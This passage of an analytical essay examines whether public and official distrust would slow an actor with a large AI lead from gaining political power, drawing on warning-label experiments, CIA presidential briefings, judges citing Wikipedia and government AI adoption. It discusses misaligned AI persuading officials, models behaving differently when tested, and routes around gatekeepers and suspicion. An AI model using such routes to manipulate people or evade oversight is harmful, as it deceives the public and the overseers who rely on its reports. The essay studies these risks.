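Each experiment gave its warning once and measured opinions soon afterwards, so it is uncertain whether the same warning would still work the tenth time. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that the effect may weaken as users get used to it, just as most people now click past cookie notices. If a warning cut persuasion by 48% the first time and each later warning were a tenth less effective than the one before, the tenth would cut it by only 19%, leaving 11.3 of the original 13.9 points.

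The opposite could happen if people remember why they were suspicious. They might collect counter-arguments for the next conversation, or decide a particular chatbot is untrustworthy and stop asking it about politics. If each warning removed 48% of the remaining persuasive effect, that effect would fall to about 2 points by the third conversation.

Existing results offer some support both for the possibility that distrust fades after a conversation and for the possibility that it lasts. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in general trust in AI after a warning, which suggests that people may start the next conversation as trusting as before. The accusation of partisan bias slightly lowered general trust and more clearly reduced people's willingness to let an AI challenge their views again. The effect of a charge that fits an existing political loyalty may therefore last longer than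 that of a neutral warning.

People's experiences with a chatbot between warnings probably matter too. When users can recognise its false claims, each one supports the warning. The quiz takers who gradually stopped following Claude did so without any warning. But if a chatbot is right every day about recipes and spreadsheets, a notice that it may be manipulative will start to look like a false alarm.

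## How leaders, officials and judges come to rely on new advisors

An official who hears from the same advisor every morning soon has a track record by which to judge that advisor. American intelligence officers have briefed incoming presidents since 1952, often daily since the mid-1970s. Presidents have varied widely in how much they relied on these briefers. George W. Bush came to depend on his about three weeks after the first one arrived. Richard Nixon kept the briefers at a distance for almost six years, from his election until his resignation.

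### What makes officials different from voters

One minister can be enough to change a policy, so a newcomer can afford to fail often. Suppose it approaches 20 officials, each of whom has a one-in-sixteen chance of coming to rely on it. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one official does so is

1 − (15/16)²⁰ ≈ 0.72

In practice officials talk to each other, so one bad experience could cost the newcomer all twenty.

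Most would-be advisors never reach the official, because a private secretary or chief of staff decides who gets a meeting and which papers the official sees. These gatekeepers keep out cranks and lobbyists. A newcomer can also gain influence through them, since an advisor who wins over the chief of staff may not need to meet the official.

Officials also answer personally for their decisions. A minister who acts on a false claim can lose her job, while a voter who believes one usually faces no consequences. This should make the minister careful, though perhaps more about whether she can defend her choice of advisor than about whether the advice is good. If she follows the intelligence services and they turn out to be wrong, she can say that anyone would have done the same. She can't say that about following an unknown advisor, even if the advice was better. Personal accountability therefore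 makes officials slower to rely on a new advisor at first. It may make them quicker once most of their colleagues use the same AI, because ignoring it then becomes harder to defend than using it.

Existing advisors, who would lose influence if a newcomer gained it, have a motive to warn officials against the newcomer. Their warnings may be correct, but officials know about the motive.

### From access to major decisions

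A new advisor usually has to get access to an official, prove useful on small matters, become part of the official's routine, and only then influence major decisions. It can stall at any of these steps. If it had an even chance of getting past each one, its chance of getting past all four would be one in sixteen, as in the example above.

*Getting to Know the President* (Helgerson, 2012), a CIA history of the intelligence briefings that presidential candidates and presidents-elect receive, gives examples of each. Helgerson led the team that briefed Bill Clinton in 1992, and he deliberately avoids judging how well presidents used the intelligence. His history is therefore better evidence of who gained access than of what changed a president's mind.

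Access can depend on small things. Shortly before Nixon's inauguration, his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, told CIA director Richard Helms to brief the National Security Council at the start of its meetings and leave before it discussed policy. At the first meeting, Nixon invited everyone to stay for lunch. Helms stayed for the whole meeting and the lunch, and sat through every later meeting too.

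An advisor with access to a leader can still fail to win the leader's confidence. In December 1968, a military team briefed Kissinger on American and Soviet nuclear forces, using only the highest estimates of Soviet strength. CIA experts in the room questioned some of the team's conclusions, Kissinger asked harder and harder questions, and he made clear afterwards that he was not satisfied. Few voters get to watch rival experts question a source in this way.

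Routine contact can end because the leader loses interest or the advice goes wrong. John McCone, CIA director under Lyndon Johnson, tried to restart regular presidential briefings, but Johnson soon grew impatient and stopped them. John F. Kennedy lost faith in the CIA within months of taking office, after the invasion of Cuba it had organised failed at the Bay of Pigs.

An advisor has to compete with every department that has a stake in a major decision. Governments normally let these departments comment or object before the leader decides. But this works only if the leader waits to hear them, and Bush did not always wait.

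### Nixon's unopened envelopes

Nixon blamed the CIA for his narrow defeat in the 1960 election, when Kennedy accused the administration of letting the Soviet Union get ahead in missiles. After he won in 1968, the agency set up an office in the basement of his campaign headquarters in New York. From 19 November its officers delivered a sealed envelope of reports to his secretary every day. A month later they learned that she had been storing the envelopes unopened.

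By then Kissinger had told the officers that nothing would reach Nixon without his approval, and he refused to pass on the formal estimates that the intelligence agencies produced together. He also asked the CIA to finish its daily brief in the afternoon instead of the early morning, which would give him the night to prepare his own comments but leave Nixon with older news.

These arrangements lasted into Nixon's presidency. Harvey (2020) notes that Kissinger attached a summary of the events he thought most important to each day's brief, and that Nixon may never have read the briefs themselves. He probably read some, though, because during the transition CIA officers occasionally got copies back with his initials. William Colby, the last of Nixon's three CIA directors, could remember only one private conversation with him.

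The CIA still had influence through Kissinger, who used its material heavily when he briefed Nixon, according to his assistant. In practice, the agency had to earn Kissinger's trust instead of the president's, and it was much more successful at that.

The change after Nixon's resignation shows how much depends on the individual leader. Colby arranged for a CIA officer to brief Vice President Gerald Ford in person every morning, starting on 1 July 1974. On 10 August, his first full day as president, Ford asked for his briefing before anything else. Helgerson writes that Ford evidently felt at a disadvantage when he discussed foreign affairs with Kissinger, and wanted to prepare. Kissinger, who had not known about the briefings, was reportedly furious.

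The CIA had found a way around the gatekeeper to a leader who wanted an independent source, though it had not become more reliable over those six weeks.

### Bush's three weeks

George W. Bush had his first briefing as the likely president-elect on 5 December 2000. Andy Card, his future chief of staff, had warned the CIA that it would have to prove its worth and could not take anything for granted just because Bush's father had once run it. Bush questioned the briefers closely and remembered what they had told him a week earlier. He approved when one of them corrected something she had said two days before.

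On 26 December, three weeks after his briefings began, Bush wanted one during a family holiday in Florida, even earlier in the morning than usual. Helgerson reads this as a sign that Bush had come to value and rely on them.

A truly new source should expect to wait longer for trust than Bush's CIA briefers did. Although they were new to him, he seems to have trusted them from the start, letting one stay in the room while he took sensitive phone calls. But he was relying on the institution that had sent them. The CIA was more than fifty years old, and he later wrote that he respected it because of his father's time there.

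As president, Bush took a briefing six mornings a week and read a written one on Sundays. In 2003 he invaded Iraq, partly because of intelligence that it had weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had none, but the best evidence of the mistake came only after the invasion. By July 2004 the CIA's director, George Tenet, had concluded that trust between him and the White House was broken, and he resigned.

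Bush continued the briefings. In early 2007 he added longer sessions, known as deep dives, with individual analysts. An early one, planned for 30 minutes, lasted 90. Some officials had reservations because Bush sometimes made fairly firm decisions based on these sessions before other departments had given their views.

The advisor therefore kept its place after being wrong about the reasons for a war, although its director did not. Bush had few alternatives, since no newspaper or think tank could give him satellite images and intercepted messages. O'Neill warned that use is poor evidence of trust when people have no alternative, and the same caution applies to a president's use of intelligence.

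Leaders can also use a source that they publicly disparage. In the fourth edition of his history, Helgerson describes how Donald Trump attacked the intelligence agencies in public during the 2016 campaign but told his briefers that "the nasty things he was saying" did not apply to them. He had 14 briefings during the ten-week transition and asked for a second session on North Korea after finding the first one useful. He hardly read the written brief. Helgerson reports that after the inauguration the briefings settled at two or three a week. Attending a briefing is weak evidence of relying on it, but Trump's public statements alone would have suggested that he wanted no briefings.

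### Judges and Wikipedia

In *Trial by Internet*, Thompson, Flanagan and colleagues (2022) tested whether Wikipedia, which anyone can edit, influences judges, even though judges should find the law in statutes and earlier decisions. They believe theirs was the first randomised field experiment on any possible influence on judges other than court procedure.

Law students and academics at Maynooth University wrote articles about 154 decisions of the Irish Supreme Court. The researchers had matched the cases in pairs by area of law, age and how often judges had cited them. They put one randomly chosen article from each pair on Wikipedia and held back the other. Then they counted how often later judgments cited each case.

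The table gives results from *User-Generated Content Shapes Judicial Reasoning* (Thompson, Luo and colleagues, 2024). It shows how many more citations each case received per month because it had an article.

| Court making the citation | Change per case per month |
|---|---|
| High Court | +0.129 |
| Court of Appeal | −0.003 |
| Supreme Court | −0.005 |
| All three | +0.122 |

Citations in the High Court rose by 66% from an average of 0.193 a month, or about ten extra citations a month across the 77 published articles. Across all three courts, citations rose by 23%, which could more easily be due to chance. Judgments also echoed the wording of the published articles.

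The effect appeared quickly. The researchers published 66 of the 77 articles in May 2020 and stopped counting at the end of December, so most had been online for less than eight months. But Wikipedia was already 19 years old, and lawyers had long looked things up on it.

Nobody in the courts had decided to trust these Wikipedia articles. As Thompson and colleagues point out, readers had no reason to think the authors had legal expertise or lacked an agenda. Wikipedia tells readers who need legal advice to consult a professional. If the students who wrote them had wanted to promote a particular reading of the law, the same method would presumably have worked, at least until another editor noticed.

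The experiment doesn't show that the Wikipedia articles changed who won any case. MIT CSAIL's *How Wikipedia influences judicial behavior* reports that the effect was especially strong for decisions that supported the citing judge's argument, so judges may have already reached a conclusion and then found a convenient precedent for it. The researchers couldn't tell whether judges read the articles themselves or got the citations from their assistants or from lawyers in the case.

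Workload may explain why only the High Court responded. It had one judicial assistant for every 76 judgments, compared with one for every 26 in the two higher courts. The High Court also differs in other ways, such as hearing witnesses, so this is only a plausible guess. If it is right, a shortage of staff can lead judges to rely on an untested source.

### Experiments with officials and algorithms

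Experiments on people who hold office are rare. *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), by Jonas Hjort and colleagues, reports one with Brazilian mayors. Telling mayors about research on reminder letters for taxpayers made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. The mayors were willing to act on evidence from outsiders, but reminder letters are cheap and offend hardly anyone, which makes them the kind of small matter on which a new advisor proves itself.

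The national security professionals in Logg's study, mentioned earlier, gave an algorithm too little weight, but other research suggests that this problem can change with experience. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly too reluctant to follow it. Those who knew a little about AI relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew the most.

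If officials follow the same curve, the riskiest period comes soon after they start using AI, when they have seen it succeed but don't yet know where it fails. This is an inference, because the study compared different people at one time and did not follow anyone over time.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets were better at judging when to follow the algorithm than 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The researchers think that military education may help, although they can't prove it. Timing could also explain part of the difference, because the cadets took the test in May 2025, whereas Horowitz and Kahn reported the public's results in June 2023, before most people had much experience of chatbots. The result may also not hold for generals, who know more about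 war than cadets do and may know less about AI.

Militaries have trusted automated systems both too little and too much. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's computer system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected its output. In 2003 faults in the Patriot missile's automated identification system contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Crews had habitually left the system on its automatic settings.

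More accurate systems don't necessarily reduce over-reliance. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more over-reliance errors with automation that was consistently highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Officials get little practice catching an advisor's errors when it rarely makes them.

### What governments use AI for

Much of the government use of AI that became public in 2025 and 2026 was for tasks such as drafting letters and summarising documents, rather than for advice on what to do. Legislators' staff, for example, use AI to summarise bills and prepare for debates.

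Some leaders have consulted AI chatbots. In March 2025 New Scientist obtained the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. He had asked it why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens industri that August that he often used chatbots for a second opinion. In October William Taylor, an American general in South Korea, said he and "Chat" had become "really close lately", and that he wanted to make better decisions. None of them said that AI had settled a major question. They seem to have tried it on small ones or used it alongside human advisors.

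The US Defense Department has given AI models much wider access to its networks. It added Google's Gemini in December 2025. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Grok would follow, and that leading models would soon be on every classified and unclassified network in the department. Grok had generated praise of Hitler six months earlier, but whatever effect this had on public trust, it did not stop the department from choosing Grok.

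Military targeting is much closer to advice on what to decide. The American Maven Smart System combines data from many sensors to help identify targets. In the 2026 war against Iran, according to Kahn and colleagues, it reportedly got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Before that war, an army unit using the system needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. Commanders still make the decision, but they have less time to question what they see, and there are far fewer people between them and the data who might notice a mistake.

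Even drafting can affect what officials decide. In October 2025 two American federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, acknowledged that their staff had used AI on rulings that contained serious errors, including made-up quotations. An intern had used ChatGPT for one ruling and a law clerk Perplexity for the other. Both judges said the drafts had gone out without the usual review, and they withdrew the rulings.

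West Midlands Police in England made a mistake with more serious consequences. To support keeping Israeli fans away from a football match in Birmingham in November 2025, the force cited an earlier match in Britain that had never taken place. The false reference came from Microsoft's Copilot. The chief constable first told MPs that his force had not used AI, then had to correct himself. He left his job in January 2026.

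In these cases, people with authority relied on material a chatbot supplied, but as far as anyone knows, nobody asked it how to rule or whom to ban. Kissinger influenced Nixon in much the same way, by choosing which events went into the summary Nixon read. A model that condenses an official's papers every morning also selects what the official reads, even if nobody has ever asked it for advice.

### The US government turns on Anthropic

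Officials can also drop an advisor even if they have no complaint about its answers. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, which makes Claude, a contract worth up to $200 million. On 27 February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a threat to the national security supply chain.

Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, a magazine essay critical of both the government and the AI industry, reports that the administration barred Anthropic from government contracts and extended the ban to businesses that use its products. The essay attributes the ban to Anthropic's terms of use, under which the company would not allow the government to use Claude for domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons beyond human control. The Defense Department held that it should be free to use a model for any lawful purpose. Anthropic challenged the ban in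 court.

The dispute was about who controls the model, and Claude's track record could not settle that. The government had some reason to care, because a military that builds its planning around a model has to know whether the supplier could restrict it during a war. Anthropic also had reason to insist on limits in advance, because it could not check what a customer did on a classified network. But the decision came only weeks after Hegseth had welcomed Grok, a chatbot with a much worse public record, whose owner, according to the essay, promised the department "patriotic" support. These officials apparently cared more about a supplier's politics and terms than about its product's reputation.

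A ban on one supplier does not necessarily reduce reliance on AI. Dispatches reports that OpenAI and xAI quickly stepped in to do what Anthropic would not. It also predicts that the administration will almost certainly have to back down, because Claude is deeply embedded in the systems of the government and its contractors. This is a critic's forecast, but an official who withdraws her trust in a day may still need months to replace the software her department runs on.

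### Treating a model as a possible insider

Governments already guard against disloyalty among useful, trusted people by vetting them, showing them only what their work requires, recording what they do, and requiring a second person's approval for the most dangerous actions. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had called for companies to treat advanced AI models in a similar way, like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised. He argued that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task.

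The case for this holds even if a model is probably loyal. In Sobel's theory, an enemy has reason to behave like a friend until the stakes are high enough, so months of good summaries are poor evidence of what a model would do in a crisis. A model may also see more of an official's papers than any one member of staff. Because many offices can use the same model, a single fault or act of sabotage could affect all of them at once.

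Some safeguards against human insiders do not work on a model, such as interviewing former employers, looking for unexplained debts and threatening prison for spying. Officials can test a model instead, but Dispatches notes that models can tell when someone is testing them and sometimes behave differently. Limits on what a model can see and do, and checks by people who have not used it, are therefore probably more useful than vetting it.

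Following those limits takes time, and busy officials will be tempted to drop them. Checking every summary of every bill would cancel out most of the benefit of using AI. Independent checks are most valuable for decisions like the invasion of Iraq, where proof that the advice was wrong comes too late to change the decision.

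## Would distrust slow an actor with a large AI lead?

The argument that distrust would slow an AI-leading actor has four premises:

- The actor can influence politics only if people believe it.
- People believe only sources they trust.
- Trust takes a long time to build.
- An actor that people already suspect cannot shorten that time.

If all four premises are true, an actor that gained a large lead tomorrow would spend years winning trust before it had much political influence, and its rivals might catch up in the meantime. If the actor can get around even one premise, the argument fails. The premises are fairly accurate for an unknown actor trying to change people's minds, but less so for a company whose product those people already use every day.

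### The case for a brake

Evolution gives one reason to expect that people would be slow to trust an actor with a large AI lead. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, a 2021 forum post, the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes reasoned that our ancestors faced strong pressure to avoid being manipulated, so strangers should have few easy ways to manipulate people now. She therefore did not expect short conversations with untrusted parties to change people's actions in important ways. She also noted that people rarely change political sides, with only about 5% of Americans switching between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017.

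Barnes made an exception for AI systems that people spend a lot of time with, such as assistants, tutors, therapists and romantic companions. Friends and partners probably influence people's views much more than campaigners do, and an AI company might be able to provide every voter with a friend, which no campaign can do. Barnes thought such products would take several years to spread and have an effect, so they would matter only if AI progress was fairly slow.

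Mercier argues that people are hard to fool. Freethink's *Hugo Mercier says we’ve been misinformed about misinformation* quotes his thesis that changing minds takes "long-established, carefully maintained trust", along with demonstrated expertise and sound arguments. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said that who vouches for a claim is what matters in the end, because that person or institution will suffer if it turns out to be false. A new actor has no reputation to lose, so people have little reason to take its word.

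Political scientists have reached similar conclusions about AI. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) expect that most people will keep consuming little political news and that public opinion will remain hard to change for long. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* adds that most people rely on a few trusted sources, so misleading AI content from less credible ones would probably have limited influence.

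A sceptical forum commenter compared AI that advises officials with human technical advisors. These advisors often exaggerate threats in their own field, and politicians sometimes trust them too much or too little, but democracies have survived this. The commenter allowed that leaders might have to defer to AI on almost everything if events became too confusing to follow even with help from advisors who disagreed with each other.

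### Influence without belief

An actor that nobody believes can still gain politically by discrediting other sources or distracting the public. Mercier gives the example of the German government in the Second World War, which knew that its own people no longer believed its propaganda and tried to discredit the BBC instead. He also says that when something goes wrong in China, the government floods social networks with celebrity gossip so that fewer people discuss the problem.

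Doubt and distraction are most useful to someone who already holds power. A government can survive if its critics give up or lose interest, but a newcomer that wants to pass a law needs people to support the law. Mercier also thinks sowing doubt works only where trust is already low.

Felix Simon argues in Transformer that governments, politicians and the news media could unintentionally erode trust in themselves by using AI carelessly. He considers this a greater danger to democracy than AI that sways voters.

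AI suppliers have another way to influence people who have never heard of them. Suppose two campaigns write their material with the same model, which produces better arguments for one of them. Voters judge the candidates, whom they already know, and have no reason to think about the supplier. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a supplier could tilt contests by deciding which positions its models will argue for, even if every campaign had equal access to the models.

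Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the AI forecast *AI 2027*, argued in a comment on Barnes's post that she had focused on exotic possibilities such as charismatic AI companions and neglected more ordinary ones. In his scenario, AI makes censorship a hundred times cheaper and propaganda twice as effective. For illustration, he supposed that each weekly hour of slanted content moved people 2 percentile points along the ideological spectrum in 2020, and that the best AI tools would raise this to 4. Journalists, speechwriters and official propagandists would still produce the content, so audiences would not have to trust a new source.

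The first premise is therefore true mainly of an actor that speaks in its own name and wants people to do something new.

### Belief without trust

People can also find an argument convincing without trusting whoever makes it. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, participants talked to an anonymous partner with no track record. Among those who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader. These participants had little reason to suspect their partner, so the experiments don't show how people would respond to a partner they actively distrusted. The warning experiments tested distrust more directly, and about half of the effect remained.

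Mercier accepts that good arguments work. In the laboratory, people give up a wrong answer to a logic puzzle quite easily when someone shows them why it is wrong, even if they had been sure of it. He thinks political views change when people have many conversations with someone they have no reason to distrust, who can answer objections and share experiences. In one experiment he mentions, canvassers' 20-minute doorstep conversations about transgender rights had a small but detectable effect.

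He doubted that anyone could hold such conversations on a large scale, because people don't have the time. Chatbots have ended the shortage of persuaders, but people's attention is still limited. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but they averaged seven exchanges over nine minutes. People seem willing to continue such a conversation once they start, although these participants were paid to start.

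Trust matters more for claims that listeners have to take on the speaker's word. An actor with superhuman persuasion but no trust should therefore find it easier to win support for a policy, such as ending rent control, than to convince people of an accusation, such as that a minister has secretly taken bribes.

### How long trust takes

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, the forum post about a politician and his AI advisor, disputes the idea that trust must come slowly. It argues that people will trust a very capable AI because they benefit from doing so, and that they are wrong to picture AI persuasion as a salesman's pitch. An AI that has already saved someone hours of work does not have to argue for its own reliability. According to the post, the difficulty will be noticing the rare occasion when the AI misleads people.

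Barnes described something similar in 2021, when she set out three levels of persuasive AI and defined each by the trust it could win:

- **Highly competent persuasion.** Someone knows that an AI may lie and fake evidence, and talks to it for as long as she likes. She has an even chance of coming away trusting it more than other sources for the next few days.
- **A companion.** After some months, the user has an even chance of being emotionally attached to the AI, which then affects her opinions about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would.
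- **An assistant.** The AI is reliably right about everyday matters. The user has an even chance of preferring its advice to her friends' on questions she cannot check, and of letting it filter her news.

Barnes estimated the chance that each would be technically possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods. She put the first at 15% and the other two at 30% each, and called these "very made-up numbers".

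The assistant she describes partly exists by late 2026. Many people use AI for information every week, but hardly any call it their main source of news, so few rely on a chatbot for their view of politics. Nobody has tested her most demanding level, which would require following people for several days after they heard a warning and talked to the AI.

Barnes wrote before ChatGPT existed and expected adoption to take years. Many of those years have now passed. An actor that gained a large lead in 2027 would not have to persuade the public to start using chatbots, but it might have to persuade them to use its own.

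It remains uncertain whether the trust a familiar assistant has earned on everyday questions carries over to politics, and how soon people would follow its political advice depends on that.

### Getting around suspicion

An actor that people distrust may benefit when someone they do trust repeats its claims. Mercier agreed with his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, that a false claim from a Harvard academic or a government official is far more convincing than anything a network of fake accounts produces. A political ally, a columnist or a respected scientist could lend credibility to an argument that began with an AI, much as the Church lent credibility to Father Coughlin.

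Relying on other people is risky because they have their own aims and may change their minds or reveal where the argument came from. If ten people knew about a hidden arrangement and each had an independent 10% chance of exposing it in a given year, the chance that it stayed secret for the year would be 35% (0.9¹⁰). People who found the argument for themselves and sincerely agree with it have no such secret to reveal, but the actor has no control over what they say next.

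The public's distrust also matters less if an actor can win over a few officials. Cody Rushing, who wrote the post about the politician and his advisor, replied to the comparison with human technical advisors that he expects a powerful AI to be more like a chief assistant and a highly competent, trusted advisor combined. It would summarise the official's documents and conversations, so the official would get information from most other sources through it. He guesses that human advisors have done limited damage because each could influence only a few decision makers, who still did most of the important thinking themselves.

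The evidence from governments so far fits the sceptics better, since officials mostly use AI to draft and summarise. But the bigger role Rushing describes could develop from those tasks. The two sides disagree partly about how capable the AI is. The commenter conceded that leaders would be strongly tempted to defer to an AI far better than they were at strategy, but did not want to call this persuasion. If such deference is the danger, teaching officials to recognise manipulative rhetoric will help less than making sure someone else reads the original documents.

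### What could slow the actor again

Exposure can make people distrust an actor they used to trust. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimated that showing people a chatbot's instructions made it less persuasive on all 60 issues they tested. But they note that such disclosure depends on what the operator reports, and an operator with something to hide may report it falsely. Outsiders would then have to find the evidence themselves.

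A widely used assistant gives researchers many chances to catch dishonest answers. Suppose it answers one political question in a hundred in a plainly dishonest way. Researchers who ask it 300 political questions have a 95% chance of getting at least one dishonest answer (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). They still have to recognise it, which is easy if the answer invents a statistic but hard if it only leaves out one side's best argument. A lie told to one minister on a private network is harder to find, because nobody else sees it.

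Warnings protect people less than the average reduction of 48% suggests. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, the AI argued against people's existing views unless these were close to neutral. An AI that agrees with its user may be harder to resist. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on an AI that gave people flattering personal advice. The more detailed labels changed how people saw the AI, but none made them less susceptible to its advice. One explanation in the paper is that people accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them. The study covered personal advice rather than politics, but a chatbot that tells partisans they are right would flatter them in much the same way.

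Political opponents have a strong motive to attack any AI that helps the other side, though their attacks may do little to change the minds of that side's supporters. People also often start to resist a new kind of influence once they notice it, whereas a computer keeps a security flaw until somebody fixes it. An actor's early successes could therefore make its later ones harder.

Competing AI systems could do more than warnings to slow the leader. Mercier says that a town's only newspaper can get away with serious errors, but one with competitors cannot, because they will point the errors out. A rival AI might not need to be as capable as the leader's to do this. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI beat the debaters mainly by making more claims in the same time, and weaker models can also write quickly. If speed remains the main advantage, a large lead in AI may bring only a small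 lead in persuasion. But a future model might persuade people in some other way that its rivals could not match.

The post about the politician is less hopeful. It argues that rival AIs may be unwilling or unable to expose each other's lies, and that officials who doubt a very capable AI will lose ground to colleagues who trust it. Barnes thought the order of events would matter. People who adopt a truthful assistant before highly persuasive AI arrives can use it to filter out manipulation. If persuasive systems spread first, whoever controls them may be able to take over any later effort to certify which AIs are truthful.

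Finally, a real company that got caught could lose customers, staff and government contracts, besides facing the public support for penalties that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found. But the consequences may be mild for a supplier with friends in government or a product that customers can't easily replace. Grok's scandals, for example, did not keep it out of the Pentagon. An actor with a large lead is especially hard to replace, because nobody else offers anything as good.

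### A rough calculation

We can compare distrust with the other things that limit AI persuasion by multiplying four quantities:

average shift = share reached × persuasive effect × share surviving distrust × share retained

The share reached is the proportion of adults who have a persuasive conversation with the AI. Surveys give a range from about 10%, the share of people worldwide who use chatbots for news each week, to 38%, the share of adults in six countries who use AI for information. The persuasive effect is 12.9 points, which Hackenburg and colleagues found among people they later contacted again. The share surviving distrust is 1 if nobody warns the audience and 0.52 if everyone receives a warning that cuts persuasion by 48%.

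The last quantity is how much of the shift remains when it matters. For one month, 39% is the middle of the range that the 2025 experiments found for GPT-4o. After five to ten months, the 12.9 points had fallen to 1.9. With the higher reach, a warning and a month's delay, the average shift across the population is

0.38 × 12.9 × 0.52 × 0.39 ≈ 1.0 point

The table gives the other combinations, in points on a scale of agreement from 0 to 100.

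| Time since the conversation | 10% reached, no warning | 10% reached, warning | 38% reached, no warning | 38% reached, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 0.7 | 4.9 | 2.5 |
| One month | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Five to ten months | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Distrust changes influence less than reach or time does. Raising reach from 10% to 38% multiplies influence by 3.8, and waiting five to ten months divides it by nearly 7. A warning divides it by about 2. Distrust would have to remove about 85% of the effect to match that wait, far more than any warning has removed in the experiments.

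This ranking could be wrong, because distrust may also reduce reach. Some people probably ask chatbots about recipes but not about news because they don't trust them with news. If distrust explained the whole gap between 10% and 38%, and also halved the effect of each conversation, it would reduce influence by a factor of 7.3 (3.8 ÷ 0.52), slightly more than the passing of time does. Distrust is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since the two figures come from different sets of countries and many people have little interest in news. But its total effect is probably larger than a factor of 2.

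The calculation also makes several other assumptions:

- Everyone the AI reaches has one conversation about the same issue, and it is as long and persuasive as those in the paid experiments.
- Nobody else changes their mind.
- No rival argues back.
- A warning reduces the lasting effect by the same proportion as the immediate one.

The first is especially generous. Most people who use a chatbot for information in a given week ask about something other than politics, and few would spend 14 minutes debating a policy with it.

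The calculation may be too low in one respect, because it allows only one conversation. Barnes pointed out that a persuader doesn't need to change someone's mind permanently if they can talk to the person again before the effect wears off. Suppose a user has one persuasive conversation a month, each adds 12.9 points, and 39% of any shift lasts until the next month. Her total shift would eventually level off at about 21 points just after each conversation (12.9 ÷ 0.61) and about 8 points just before the next. Nobody has tested whether effects add up like this. They may well not, since a tenth conversation about rent control would contain fewer new arguments than the first, and Claude became less persuasive as Liu and colleagues' quiz went on.

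### An established supplier and a newcomer

Reach gives the owner of a popular assistant a huge advantage over an actor that starts from nothing. ChatGPT reaches about 34% of adults in six countries each week. If its owner used it to persuade all of them and everyone had heard a warning, the immediate average shift would be

0.34 × 12.9 × 0.52 ≈ 2.3 points

A newcomer that reached 1% of adults, none of whom distrusted it, would produce a shift of 0.13 points. The distrusted supplier would have about 18 times as much influence. Even if everyone were willing to believe a newcomer, its main difficulty would be that few people hear it.

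The newcomer may struggle to reach people as well as to get their attention, and a persuasive model is of little use to an actor that cannot reach its audience. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messaging services and other platforms check who is using them, and expect these checks to become stricter as AI grows more powerful.

A newcomer could avoid this delay by supplying its model to a company that already has users. That company would then be vouching for the model, and people who type a question into a familiar search box may not notice that a different AI is answering. But the newcomer would give up some control, because the company could test the model, change its instructions or remove it. If the newcomer's model were much better than any other, it could probably find such a partner quickly. It could also try to influence officials, since it would only need to reach a few of them,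 but it would first have to get past their staff.

An established supplier has problems that a newcomer does not. Its users know how the assistant normally behaves, and many would notice if it began to raise politics while they were planning dinner. The supplier could limit the assistant to questions that users ask anyway, but this would greatly reduce the 34%. It also has revenue to lose and thousands of employees, any of whom might object. It could exploit its reputation for being right about recipes and spreadsheets, but would risk losing that reputation.

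The supplier may also be a government, or answer to one. Nyhan and colleagues see state control over AI development as one of the main political risks of AI, because a regime could build its preferred account of events into the models. A government that controls the most popular assistant can begin with an audience that somebody else built, as the Nazis did when they took over German radio. It can also restrict rival assistants and punish people who expose it, which removes two of the main protections against a private supplier.

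### From attitudes to power

We can't infer how many votes would change from a shift in average agreement. Suppose that average support for a policy rises by 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. If everyone moves from 60 to 65, no one changes sides. If one person in twenty moves from 0 to 100 and nobody else moves, 5% of people change sides. The calculation gives the same result in both cases. Voters also choose candidates for many reasons besides one policy, and the AI in Lin and colleagues' American experiment moved opinions of Trump and Harris much less than other AIs have moved opinions of policies.

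People may also change their attitudes without changing their behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI conversations could change behaviour, but that their effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated. In its second study, the strategies that people said taught them the most also changed their attitudes the most (a correlation of 0.85), but there was no such relationship with behaviour (−0.16). Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes, but the least effective way to get them to act.

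An actor therefore can't assume that the model best at changing opinions will also win the most votes. Small shifts in attitude aren't necessarily harmless either, because a conversation that barely changes someone's opinion might still lead them to sign a petition or vote.

Winning votes is also only one route to power, and it is slow. Even if an actor gained the public's complete trust tomorrow, it would usually still have to wait for an election, and then for legislatures and courts to act. An actor that won over the right minister would not need to wait for an election, though the courts could still delay it.
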